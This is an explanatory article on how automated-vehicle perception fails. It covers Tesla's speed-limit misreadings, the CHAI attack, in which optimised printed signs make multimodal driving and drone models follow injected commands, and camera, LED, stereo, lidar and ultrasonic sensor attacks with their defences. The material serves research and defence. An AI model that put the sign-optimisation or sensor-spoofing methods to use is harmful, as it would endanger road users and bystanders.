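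Other inputs can also mislead a car. Tesla's Contextual Max Speed, the function that Johanna.be switched off, adjusts the maximum speed based on visual cues around the car. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, ETSC accepts using road layout but objects to using other cars' speed, because those drivers may be exceeding the legal limit.

### Replies from Tesla and the authorities

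*Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (Reuters, 2026) reports that neither Tesla nor the RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system in Europe, responded to requests for comment. Earlier in September, Tesla had published its own European study, which concluded that cars using the system do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. Auto.cz reports that the study covered more than 100 million km in five countries and found 4.1 times fewer collisions than in Teslas that people drove themselves.

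Those figures cover far more driving than the Belgian test, but they don't measure how well the car determines speed limits. A car that keeps pace with traffic at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone is still speeding. Independent researchers say Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety statistics, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

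A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, told Reuters that it is a learning system that adapts over time and that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". That is the legal position, but a driver who trusts the display will not know there is anything to correct. The RDW had earlier defended its own approval in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which mentions more than 1,000 RDW test runs and continued monitoring on the road.

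Johanna.be is not a neutral tester, since it released its report before an expected EU decision and asked the authorities to reconsider their approvals. It also tested only one car on a few streets, so the 55% and 90% are poor estimates for Europe as a whole. Still, the group published video clips, brought a second car as a control and reported that the Tesla was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. The cases in which the screen displayed 30 and then 50 are also hard to attribute to bias.

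Tesla has since begun releasing a newer version of the software, with better recognition of road signs, to selected customers, according to Paul in *Tesla’s FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag*. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that an EU committee is due to discuss the system on 15 December 2026. To win Germany's support, Tesla agreed to let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The cap applies to the limit the software detects, so if it mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone, a driver can still set the car to 55.

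## Signs with written commands for driving models

In some experimental cars and drones, a multimodal model chooses the next action, and a printed sign can make it choose a dangerous one. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University describe a scene in which a car waits while pedestrians cross in front of it. In the unaltered scene, the model outputs an instruction to brake. When the researchers add a sign with a short written command, it outputs an instruction to drive on. The attack's name is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine.

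The stickers in the 2018 experiment made a network misread a stop sign. In CHAI, the model reads the sign correctly but treats a stranger's words as instructions it should follow. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the two attacks in separate categories because they need different defences. A network that recognised every sign perfectly would be immune to stickers, but it could still follow a command that a stranger had written on a sign.

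An ordinary sign classifier can't mistakenly follow a command written on a sign, because it can only choose from a fixed list of labels. A multimodal model can read a handwritten detour notice and work out what it means for the car. The CHAI attack exploits this ability, which developers want for rare situations that no training set covers.

### How the task and the scene get mixed

Burbano and colleagues describe the models they attacked with this formula:

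y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here p is the developer's written task, such as choosing the car's next action, and I is the camera picture. The image encoder f_v converts I, and the text converter f_t converts p, into the same kind of numbers. The language model f_l uses both sets of numbers to produce the answer, y. The words on a sign are part of I, but nothing in the numbers reliably marks them as a stranger's words, or the task as the developer's.

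Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the result "trust boundary confusion". Conventional software keeps trusted commands separate from outside data. A driving model can't distrust everything in the picture, because a genuine "road closed" sign should overrule a passenger who wants to go straight on. An arrow on an advertisement shouldn't overrule the passenger, but the model receives both as pixels, with no record of who put up either one.

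A human driver usually considers who put a sign there and why. Most drivers would obey a board held by a worker in a reflective jacket beside a closed lane, but ignore the same words on a piece of cardboard held by a teenager. Drivers can be fooled too, such as by someone in a stolen jacket, but they know that only some people have the authority to direct traffic.

### Choosing the words, then the appearance

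The attacker in CHAI can place a sign in the camera's view, knows the model's written task and can try out pictures on the model, but can't see its weights. The attacker looks for a single sign that works in as many pictures as possible:

maximise over π the number of pictures i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

In this formula, f is the whole model, π stands for the sign's wording and appearance, g pastes the sign into picture Iᵢ, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants.

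In the first stage, a second language model suggests short phrases. A program pastes each phrase into the pictures in plain, high-contrast lettering and queries the target model. It then reports how often the phrase worked, so that the language model can improve its next suggestions. This produces a list of about ten phrases. In the second stage, the program searches for the best combination of phrase and colours. It tries a batch of combinations, keeps the most successful and draws the next batch mostly from combinations similar to those.

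A sign's wording matters more than its appearance. In the drone landing test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, signs succeeded in 6.3% of trials with optimised colours but poorly chosen words, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.75% with both optimised. The increase from 25.5% to 72.75% is hard to explain if the model simply obeys any text it can read. The UC Santa Cruz team says in *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that it doesn't yet know why appearance has such an effect.

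Requiring the sign to work in many pictures also makes it more useful to an attacker, who can't know exactly what the camera will record. When the researchers optimised a sign for each landing picture separately, the success rate rose to 84.35%, but on new pictures it fell to 48.44%, compared with 71.38% for the shared sign.

### Three tests and two models

The driving test used street photos from a public collection and the questions from DriveLM, a research driving system. For each scene, the model received six pictures, three facing forward and three facing back, and answered questions about what was there, what would happen next and what the car should do. The researchers defined the correct action as the one the model chose most often in eleven runs without the sign.

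The other two tests used simulated drones. In one, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either a crowded roof or an empty one, and the sign was on the crowded roof. In the other, a drone used CloudTrack to search for a police car. In CloudTrack, a detector finds cars and a multimodal model compares each one with a description. The attacker put text on an ordinary car so that the model would mistake it for the police car.

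The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on the machine itself. They compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that makes a separate sign for each picture without refining it. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% | 81.92% |
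| Driving | InternVL | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% | 51.25% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.25% | 72.75% | 71.38% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.00% | 92.00% | 91.00% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 14.50% | 42.50% | 92.50% | 66.50% |

The university's announcement lists attack success rates of 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. The landing and tracking figures come from the first version of *CHAI* (2025), and the table uses the revised figures. The revision also cut SceneTAP's rate for tracking with InternVL from 82.5% to 42.5%, which increased CHAI's lead there from 10 percentage points to 50.

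InternVL's driving results look worse for the model than they are for the attack. Even without a sign, it gave the attacker's answer in 29% of trials. If the sign never prevented such an error, it changed the outcome in about 36% of the remaining trials, compared with 81% for GPT-4o:

InternVL: (54.74 − 29.41) / (100 − 29.41) ≈ 0.36

GPT-4o: (81.78 − 6.22) / (100 − 6.22) ≈ 0.81

The model that made fewer mistakes on its own was much easier to hijack. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading. That is plausible, but comparing two models can't confirm it, because they differ in many other ways.

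The three tests also measure somewhat different weaknesses. *QuISE* (2026), a defence against misleading text in images, distinguishes text that a model takes as evidence about a scene from text that it takes as an instruction. The text on the decoy car is a false label, and researchers found in 2021 that a written label could make the image-and-caption model CLIP misidentify what was in a photo. The sign in the paper's landing example gives false information about the roof, so only the driving test clearly involves a command.

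### A robot car in a corridor

The team then printed its signs and tested them with a small robot car in a university building. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers put the sign on that robot or beside the route, and varied the lighting and positions.

| Sign's position | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| On the robot in front | 87.76% | 54.29% |
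| Beside the route | 92.50% | 42.14% |

The percentages appear to come from separate photos taken by the robot's camera, so they probably measure how often the model gave a wrong command rather than how often the robot crashed. They still show that the attack works with printed signs, in poor light and through a real camera lens.

GPT-4o's written explanation is the best evidence of where the model went wrong. It described the robot in front, read the sign correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, yet concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one at least shows that GPT-4o didn't misread the sign or overlook the robot.

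The researchers also tried a conventional computed patch in the landing test. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. This suggests that readable text is the more practical attack on such systems, although the patch test used a third model, LLaVA, so the rates are not directly comparable. However, bystanders can notice readable text more easily. The team partly addressed this by using signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which also misled GPT-4o.

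### What this means for cars on the road

Nobody has demonstrated CHAI on a car now on sale. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), Ismail writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The sign readers that researchers have fooled in production cars recognize speed limits and stop signs, so a written sentence would probably not affect them.

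The driving test also used only still photos, and the score depended only on the model's answer. Many real cars have a separate emergency brake that reacts to obstacles regardless of what the planning software decides, and it might prevent the collision. The drone landing test included a moving simulation, in which the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

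Both models date from 2024, and the team used them without extra training for driving. Newer models don't all behave the same way. Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, by adding plain text to pictures. The text was either a useful warning or a misleading instruction, and it conflicted with what the user had asked for. GPT-5 could read the text well but mostly ignored it, whether it was useful or not. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude followed the text more often, even when it was misleading.

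These lower rates don't mean that the problem has gone away, because Chang and colleagues did not optimise their text for each model, as was done for CHAI's signs. Their models also had an explicit user request that competed with the text, while CHAI's driving model had only a general question about what the car should do, so a car with a fixed route might be harder to divert than the 81.8% suggests.

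An attacker may not need to test signs on the target model first. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that chooses the wording and location without any access to the target, and reports that the method works across different models and tasks.

Driving models can be sensitive to wording even when the text comes through a trusted channel. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning and accepts navigation commands as text. Realistic changes to the wording of those commands altered both the reasoning and the planned path. Attacks aimed at the reasoning succeeded 43% of the time in one test and 38% in another.

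### Defences

Removing all text from the picture would stop the attack. It blocked every attack on an object-sorting robot in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), by Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues. Warning the model in its written task blocked 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and a two-stage check blocked 85% to 100%.

A car needs to be able to read, although a sorting robot may not. Chang and colleagues used an image-editing system based on GPT-4o to measure what is lost when a filter removes all embedded instructions. With the filter, the system never followed misleading text, but it never followed legitimate notices either. Removing only text that is irrelevant to the task, as *QuISE* does, would probably not help much on a road either, because a fake traffic instruction is relevant to driving.

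Another option is to authenticate signs, so that the model follows only those from a known source. UC Santa Cruz mentions this as future work, but Burbano and colleagues expect it to work only in closed settings, such as a home where the device can recognize everyone who may give it orders. On a public street, a car may have to follow a sign held up by a stranger, such as a road worker after an accident.

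Chang and colleagues propose a defence that splits the decision into three separate calls to the model. In the first, the model lists all the text and symbols in the picture. In the second, it compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. In the third, it plans the action using only the source it chose. With this defence, the image-editing system followed the most effective misleading text 0.67% of the time, down from 28.67%, and used legitimate notices in the same format 86% of the time, up from 53.33%.

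The judging step is essential. When the researchers used only the first step, the rate at which Gemini followed misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36%, presumably because the model gave more attention to all text. With both steps, the rate fell to 0.7%.

The team also tried the defence on edited street scenes. The unprotected model turned because of an advertisement and drove past a "road closed" sign, while the protected one ignored the advertisement and stopped at the sign. Each result comes from a single example. The defence's three calls in a row may also take too long in traffic. The judging step evaluates what a sign says and whether it fits the scene but can't check who put it there, so a convincing fake closure sign would probably pass.

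Liu and colleagues want systems to record where each piece of text came from and limit which actions it can influence. One such rule might let roadside text make a car slow down or stop, but never let it override the detection of a pedestrian. This would have blocked the attack at the crossing, even if the model treated the sign as a real instruction. It would not prevent someone from stopping a car with a fake sign, as the prankster in the stop sign T-shirt did to a Waymo.

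## Failures that begin in the camera or microphone

A camera can lose the number on a sign before any neural network processes the picture. It divides the view into a fixed grid of pixels, records a limited range of brightness and collects light only during short exposures. More training can help a network make better guesses from a poor picture, but it can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

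### How many pixels a sign covers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for the height of a sign in a picture, counted in rows of pixels:

rows = (F × H / Z) × (R / S)

F is the focal length of the lens, H is the sign's height, Z is the sign's distance from the camera, R is the number of rows on the sensor and S is the sensor's height. The team's camera comes from the reference hardware for Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving platform. It has a 12 mm lens and a sensor 3.26 mm high with 1,088 rows. The table applies the formula to a sign 75 cm tall and includes a 4 mm lens for comparison.

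| Distance | 12 mm lens | 4 mm lens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 94 rows | 31 rows |
| 100 m | 30 rows | 10 rows |
| 200 m | 15 rows | 5 rows |

If the digits take up a third of the sign's height, they are 5 pixels high at 200 metres with the longer lens, so a 3 and an 8 differ by a pixel or two. The shorter lens makes everything smaller but covers about 72 degrees from side to side instead of 27, which helps at junctions. Apollo uses both kinds for traffic lights, with the long-lens camera as the main one and a wide one as backup.

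A person with normal eyesight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across. Each pixel behind the 12 mm lens covers slightly less than that, so within its narrow field this camera is about as sharp as the centre of the eye. But the camera is fixed in one direction on the car, while a driver can look straight at any sign.

### Glare and dynamic range

Each light-sensitive cell on a sensor collects electric charge during the exposure. Once the cell is full, extra light makes no difference and the pixel is white. In deep shadow, the charge is so small that electronic noise hides it. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels it can record at once.

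Suppose a camera can record a brightness ratio of 2,000 to 1 in a single exposure, and a shaded sign stands in front of a sky 30,000 times as bright as the sign's darkest parts. An exposure short enough to capture the sky turns much of the sign black. A longer exposure shows the sign but turns the sky white, and stray light inside the lens may wash out the sign as well.

The eye copes better because each part of the retina adjusts its own sensitivity. A low sun can still dazzle a driver, but the driver notices at once and can lower the visor or slow down. A car needs software that detects when its cameras have stopped working well.

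This software is the focus of a US investigation into Tesla's supervised driving system, which relies on cameras alone. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened the investigation in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise conditions such as glare, fog or dust, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla updated the software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents, according to further analysis. There appears to have been no recall so far.

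Sunlight can also spoil a sign's image when it falls on only part of the sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier classified it as 80 km/h. People can see the patch of light too, so this attack works much like a sticker.

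### Merging several exposures

High dynamic range (HDR) imaging reduces the problem of glare. In its most common form, the camera takes several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merges them. The short exposures keep the detail in bright areas, and the long ones keep it in shadow. In the example above, adding an exposure one sixteenth as long would extend the range from 2,000 to 1 to about 32,000 to 1.

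The merging software assumes that the light stays the same from one exposure to the next. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption by aiming a pulsed light at eight camera systems. The pulses added more light to some exposures than to others, and the merged pictures came out too dark, too bright or low in contrast, depending on the camera.

The extra light made some pictures darker. 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera were extremely dark compared with pictures taken under steady light. The Wyze camera switched to its low-visibility response in all ten trials with the pulsed light, but in none with steady light or random flashing rates. The exact cause is uncertain because manufacturers keep their merging software secret. One plausible cause is that a pulse makes the long exposure too bright, and the software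 then darkens the whole picture to compensate.

The team also tested the light on a parked car running openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the screen no longer displayed the system's planned path. Because the car was stationary, the test doesn't show how openpilot would have driven. The effect was strongest at night, at short range and with the light pointing almost directly at the camera.

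As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compared the exposures before merging them and discarded any that didn't fit with the others. In a controlled night-time test, their program found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The team tested its own merging software because it had no access to the software in commercial cameras. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by recording bright and dark detail at the same time.

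### LED signs that flicker

Electronic speed limit signs can fail in a similar way without an attacker. Most control the brightness of their LEDs by switching them on and off very quickly. The light looks constant to a person but appears to flicker on camera, an effect Deegan (2018) calls "LED flicker" in a paper titled *LED flicker*. People see steady light if the LEDs switch on and off more than about 90 times a second, according to Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021), in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*.

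Suppose a sign lights up for 1 millisecond in every 10, and the camera exposes each frame for 0.5 milliseconds. An exposure catches some light if it starts during the pulse or up to 0.5 milliseconds before it. That gives it a window of 1.5 milliseconds in every 10:

(1 + 0.5) / 10 = 15%

The camera captures the sign in about 15% of frames, and the sign is lit for the entire exposure in only 5% of frames. The eye blends the pulses of light, so a person sees a steady sign at a tenth of its full brightness.

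These frames follow a regular pattern. At exactly 30 frames a second, each exposure starts 33.3 milliseconds after the last one, so its position in the sign's 10-millisecond cycle shifts by 3.3 milliseconds and returns to the start after three frames. The sign then registers either in every third frame or in none. The chance that it registers in every third frame is 3 × 15%, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance that it stays dark for as long as the timing holds. In practice, the camera's and sign's clocks drift slowly relative to each other, so the sign would alternate between the two states. Small timing differences can change what the camera records. In an example from Wittpahl and colleagues, a light switching 180 times a second looks constant at 30 frames a second, but one switching 180.5 times a second seems to pulse every two seconds.

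Voting over several frames doesn't help if the sign is dark in most of them. This may be part of the reason the Tesla in Thatcham's test had trouble with LED signs.

A camera always catches a pulse if its exposure lasts at least one full cycle of the light, which is about 11 milliseconds for a light switching 90 times a second. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of light and camera, and the light was easier to distinguish from its background with an exposure of 11 milliseconds than with one of 5. But an 11-millisecond exposure blurs moving objects and lets in 22 times as much light as a 0.5-millisecond one, which can saturate the sensor in sunshine. LED signs are therefore hardest to record in bright daylight, when cameras use their shortest exposures.

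Road authorities could also make the signs flicker faster. In a webinar from ATSSA, an American association of road safety companies, experts suggested a rate above 200 times a second as a starting point. In the example, doubling the rate from 100 to 200 while keeping the sign lit for a tenth of the time would raise the share of frames only from 15% to 20%:

(0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 20%

At 200 flashes a second, a camera that exposes for 5 milliseconds or more would always catch a pulse. Guaranteeing a pulse in a 0.5-millisecond exposure would take about 2,000 flashes a second. The sign manual from Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the refresh rate among the things to consider for automated driving.

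### Cameras that expose one row at a time

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the sensor's rows one after another from top to bottom. In the camera that Guo and colleagues used, each row starts 0.03 milliseconds after the one above. A sign 94 rows high therefore takes almost 3 milliseconds to record, so its top and bottom show slightly different moments.

A pulse from the LED sign in the example would reach only the roughly 50 rows whose exposure falls within the 1.5-millisecond window, so the picture would contain at most about half of the sign. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes such damage on temporary speed limit displays and message boards at roadworks. Parts of characters go missing and words are cut short in the picture, while a driver at the same spot sees the whole message.

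In an attack they call GhostStripe, Guo and colleagues lit an ordinary printed sign with coloured LEDs that changed too quickly for people to notice. A passer-by would see a sign with a lamp shining on it, but the camera's rolling shutter recorded a different colour in each group of rows, so the sign had stripes in the image.

The stripes also had to stay in the same place on the sign from frame to frame. If the lamp's timing is slightly off, the stripes roll up or down the picture and the label keeps changing, which the car might detect as a fault. The sign's image also grows and moves as the car approaches, so the researchers tracked the car and continually adjusted the lamp.

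In tests on a stop sign with a real car moving at about 10 km/h, random stripes almost never fooled the classifier. Stripes designed to fool it, but not carefully timed, produced a wrong label in 54.5% of frames on average, and the label was unstable. Careful timing raised the figure to 81.5% without any access to the car. A second version used a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable to detect when each frame began, which let the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gave. The classifier then labelled the stop sign "priority road" in 83.2% of frames. For this version, an attacker would need physical access to the car, for example through a garage.

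Driving systems use this camera, but the classifier was a small network that the team trained on German signs, so the results are weak evidence about cars on sale. Strong sunlight also weakened the attack because it overpowered the lamp's light. At an exposure of 4 milliseconds, the classifier did not produce the chosen label at any distance, because each row collected light for so long that the colours of neighbouring rows blended and the stripes disappeared. Longer exposures would protect against both GhostStripe and LED flicker, but Guo and colleagues note that fast-moving cars usually need short exposures to avoid blur.

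The network causes part of the failure. The detector located the sign almost perfectly despite the stripes, so the sign's outline had survived. A person looking at the striped picture might well recognise a stop sign, although the team did not test this. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would remove the stripes but costs more. It also would not help with an LED sign that happens to be dark during the exposure.

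### Depth from two cameras

Some cars and robots use two cameras side by side to estimate how far away things are. The same object appears in a slightly different position in each picture, and the shift is larger when the object is close. Software finds matching points in the two pictures and calculates the distance:

distance = f × B / d

Here B is the gap between the cameras, d is the shift in pixels and f is the focal length, also in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels.

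If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, each stripe in the left picture matches both the correct stripe in the right picture and that stripe's neighbours. Shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels fit almost equally well, which the formula converts to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. If the software matches the wrong stripe, the object seems to jump several metres.

In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida reported that simple visual patterns can trick several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system in the vehicle behind judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Rampazzi stresses that a striped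 fence can have the same effect without any attacker. The announcement gives no figure for how often the errors occurred.

Stripes alone don't always fool the model. In a test reported in *DepthVanish* (2025), the model estimated that a patch with a simple repeating pattern was 7.1 metres away, when it was actually 7 metres away. The edges of the patch and the objects around it don't repeat, so a model that uses them can rule out the wrong matches. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that effective patches combined repeated blocks with many gaps and sharp detail. The Florida team also found that a small pattern could be enough if it was in the right place.

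In these cases both cameras deliver sharp pictures, and the error arises in the matching software. The optical limit is a separate problem that affects every object, striped or not. At 100 metres, the two cameras in the example produce a shift of only 3 pixels, so a one-pixel error changes the estimate to 75 or 150 metres. A higher resolution or a wider gap between the cameras would reduce that error, but the software could still match the wrong stripe.

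The Florida researchers therefore modified the conventional algorithm to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and changed how the AI models respond to such patterns. They tested these changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. Rampazzi prefers this approach to training on more examples of difficult patterns because it addresses the cause of the error.

People can make the same mistake. When someone stares at wallpaper with a regular pattern, the brain may match a motif seen by one eye with a different motif seen by the other, so that the wall seems nearer or farther away than it is. This rarely matters on the road, because the eyes are only about 6 centimetres apart and people judge the distance of objects more than a few metres away largely from other cues, such as familiar size, perspective and movement.

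### Tape over a camera or lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses, so it doesn't have to match two pictures. But its light still has to pass through a window on the outside of the car. Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) reports that researchers from Munich presented an attack in August 2026 that uses a particular kind of tape over a lidar or a camera. They call it a perspective-shift attack, which suggests that the tape makes objects appear in the wrong place instead of just blocking the view.

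Laskov's summary gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the attack is. The attacker has to touch the car, but the sensors are easy to reach, and Laskov doubts that many owners check them for tape. A driver whose glasses suddenly made everything appear shifted would notice at once, but to detect the same problem, a car would need to compare the suspect sensor with its other sensors or with its own earlier measurements.

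### Sounds that only a microphone picks up

Young people can hear tones up to about 20 kilohertz (kHz), or 20,000 vibrations a second, and the limit falls with age. Many microphones respond to higher tones as well. Their output is also not quite proportional to the sound pressure. If s is the incoming sound, the output is roughly

output = a × s + b × s²

where b is much smaller than a. The squared term creates new frequencies. Suppose two equally loud tones arrive, one at 25 kHz and one at 26 kHz, neither of which people can hear. Squaring their sum multiplies one tone by the other, and a standard rule of trigonometry gives the result:

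2 × cos(A) × cos(B) = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

The product of the two tones therefore contains one tone at the difference, 1 kHz, and another at the sum, 51 kHz. Squaring each tone separately also adds tones at 50 and 52 kHz. Before a device turns the signal into numbers, a filter normally removes frequencies too high for the recording, including the original tones and the new ones around 50 kHz. Only the 1 kHz tone remains. It was never in the room, but it arose in the membrane or amplifier, before the filter, so the filter passes it as it would a real 1 kHz sound.

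The ear's response to sound isn't perfectly proportional either. When two violins play loud high notes, listeners sometimes hear a faint third note at the difference between their frequencies. But ultrasound barely stimulates the inner ear, so people normally hear no such note from two tones at 25 and 26 kHz.

Speech is a mixture of many tones, and an attacker can shift them all into the ultrasonic range so that the microphone shifts them back. Researchers at Zhejiang University demonstrated this in a 2017 paper called *DolphinAttack*. With silent commands, they made Siri start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched another phone to airplane mode through Google's assistant and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. The speech recognisers correctly transcribed words that were in the signal. The fault lay in the microphones and in assistants that followed commands from anyone. In those tests,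 the attack worked from at most a couple of metres away.

Hardware can suppress ultrasound before it reaches the part of the microphone that distorts it. The 2017 paper noted that one of the phones it tested, the iPhone 6 Plus, already resisted the commands well. Software can look for traces that the distortion leaves behind. If m is the speech signal riding on an ultrasonic tone, squaring the combination produces

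(1 + m)² = 1 + 2m + m²

The term 2m is the command, and m² is a distortion that ordinary speech doesn't have. The Zhejiang team trained a classifier and found it feasible to tell recovered commands from spoken ones.

Later phones and speakers mostly limit what an unknown voice can do. Many can learn their owner's voice, and phones often have to be unlocked before they carry out sensitive requests. A cloned voice can defeat the voice check but not the lock. In 2023, researchers in Texas and Colorado used an attack called NUIT to show that commands near the upper limit of human hearing still worked on a range of phones and smart speakers. An attack that hides a command in an audible recording exploits the speech recogniser rather than the microphone, so better microphones would not stop it.

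### What more sensors can and can't fix

Radar works in glare and fog, and a lidar supplies its own light, so both can detect a stopped car that a dazzled camera misses. The benefit of combining several kinds of sensor, called sensor fusion, depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, each missing 5% of obstacles and reporting an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes.

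| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either sensor detects something | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both sensors detect something | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Neither rule improves both figures. Under the first, an attacker can make the car brake by faking an obstacle to one sensor, and under the second, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by blinding one sensor. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on automated vehicles, similarly notes that as cars combine more sensors, attackers exploit the redundancy that should make the cars safer. Real systems weigh the evidence more finely than these rules, but they can't entirely avoid the trade-off.

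Elon Musk gave a version of this argument when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik quotes him as saying that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse, and that people drive with eyes alone. The first claim could be true in clear weather, where a second sensor may add more false alarms than useful detections, but it is much less convincing in the conditions NHTSA is investigating. People also crash in fog, and their ability to drive without radar doesn't show that a camera with a smaller dynamic range than the eye can do as well.

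Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an obstacle exists, either. A single camera gives an object's direction but only an indirect estimate of its distance. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that places false lidar points along the line from the camera to a real object. These points fit the camera's picture, so the software accepts them and puts the object at the wrong distance. The attack worked against several ways of combining the two sensors.

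Sensor fusion also needs accurate clocks. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that exploit this need. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. If the software combines a new camera picture with lidar data that is a tenth of a second old, a parked car ahead appears 2.8 metres farther away than it is.

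Each added sensor also has its own weaknesses. Thermal cameras detect people and animals in darkness, fog and smoke, but heise online's *Study* reports that University of Florida researchers could fool them with other heat sources and make them detect obstacles that weren't there. Filters work well for narrower purposes. An infrared filter, for example, blocks attacks that use invisible infrared light, but it can't block the visible light of GhostStripe without also blocking the camera's view of the sign.

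Radar and lidar help little with reading a speed limit, because a 30 sign and an 80 sign have the same shape and stand at the same distance. A second camera with a different exposure time could reveal GhostStripe's stripes or capture a lit LED sign that the first camera recorded as dark.

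## The same distorted images shown to people and models

In 2018, people recognised distorted photographs far better than neural networks did. By 2025, the best networks matched or beat the best people at the same kind of task, although they still tended to fail on different pictures from those people got wrong.

In early laboratory tests, people and neural networks sorted the same photographs into 16 everyday categories. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that people sorted distorted photographs much more accurately than networks did. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that the gap had narrowed. By then, developers were training networks on far larger collections of images.

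### Distortions that models had already seen

Part of this progress may have come from training on distorted images rather than from a better ability to handle unfamiliar ones. ImageNet-C, a standard test from 2019, adds noise, blur, artificial weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. If a network trained only on clean ImageNet pictures scored well, that was evidence that it could handle distortions it had not been trained on. But the web is full of blurry and badly compressed pictures, so the training data for web-trained models includes many such images.

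Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large collection of web images and easily found some that resembled those in ImageNet-C. They also compared the collections using the numbers that CLIP's encoder produces for each picture. On a common measure of distance between sets of images, the web pictures were about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the team's own new test. The team also cites models' lower scores on the new test as evidence that its images are less familiar to them, but familiar images can also be hard to recognise.

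### Six artificial distortions

The new test, LAION-C, distorts photographs in six ways that are very rare on the web, each at five strengths. It has more than 130,000 pictures in 16 categories, including dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on it and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the pictures.

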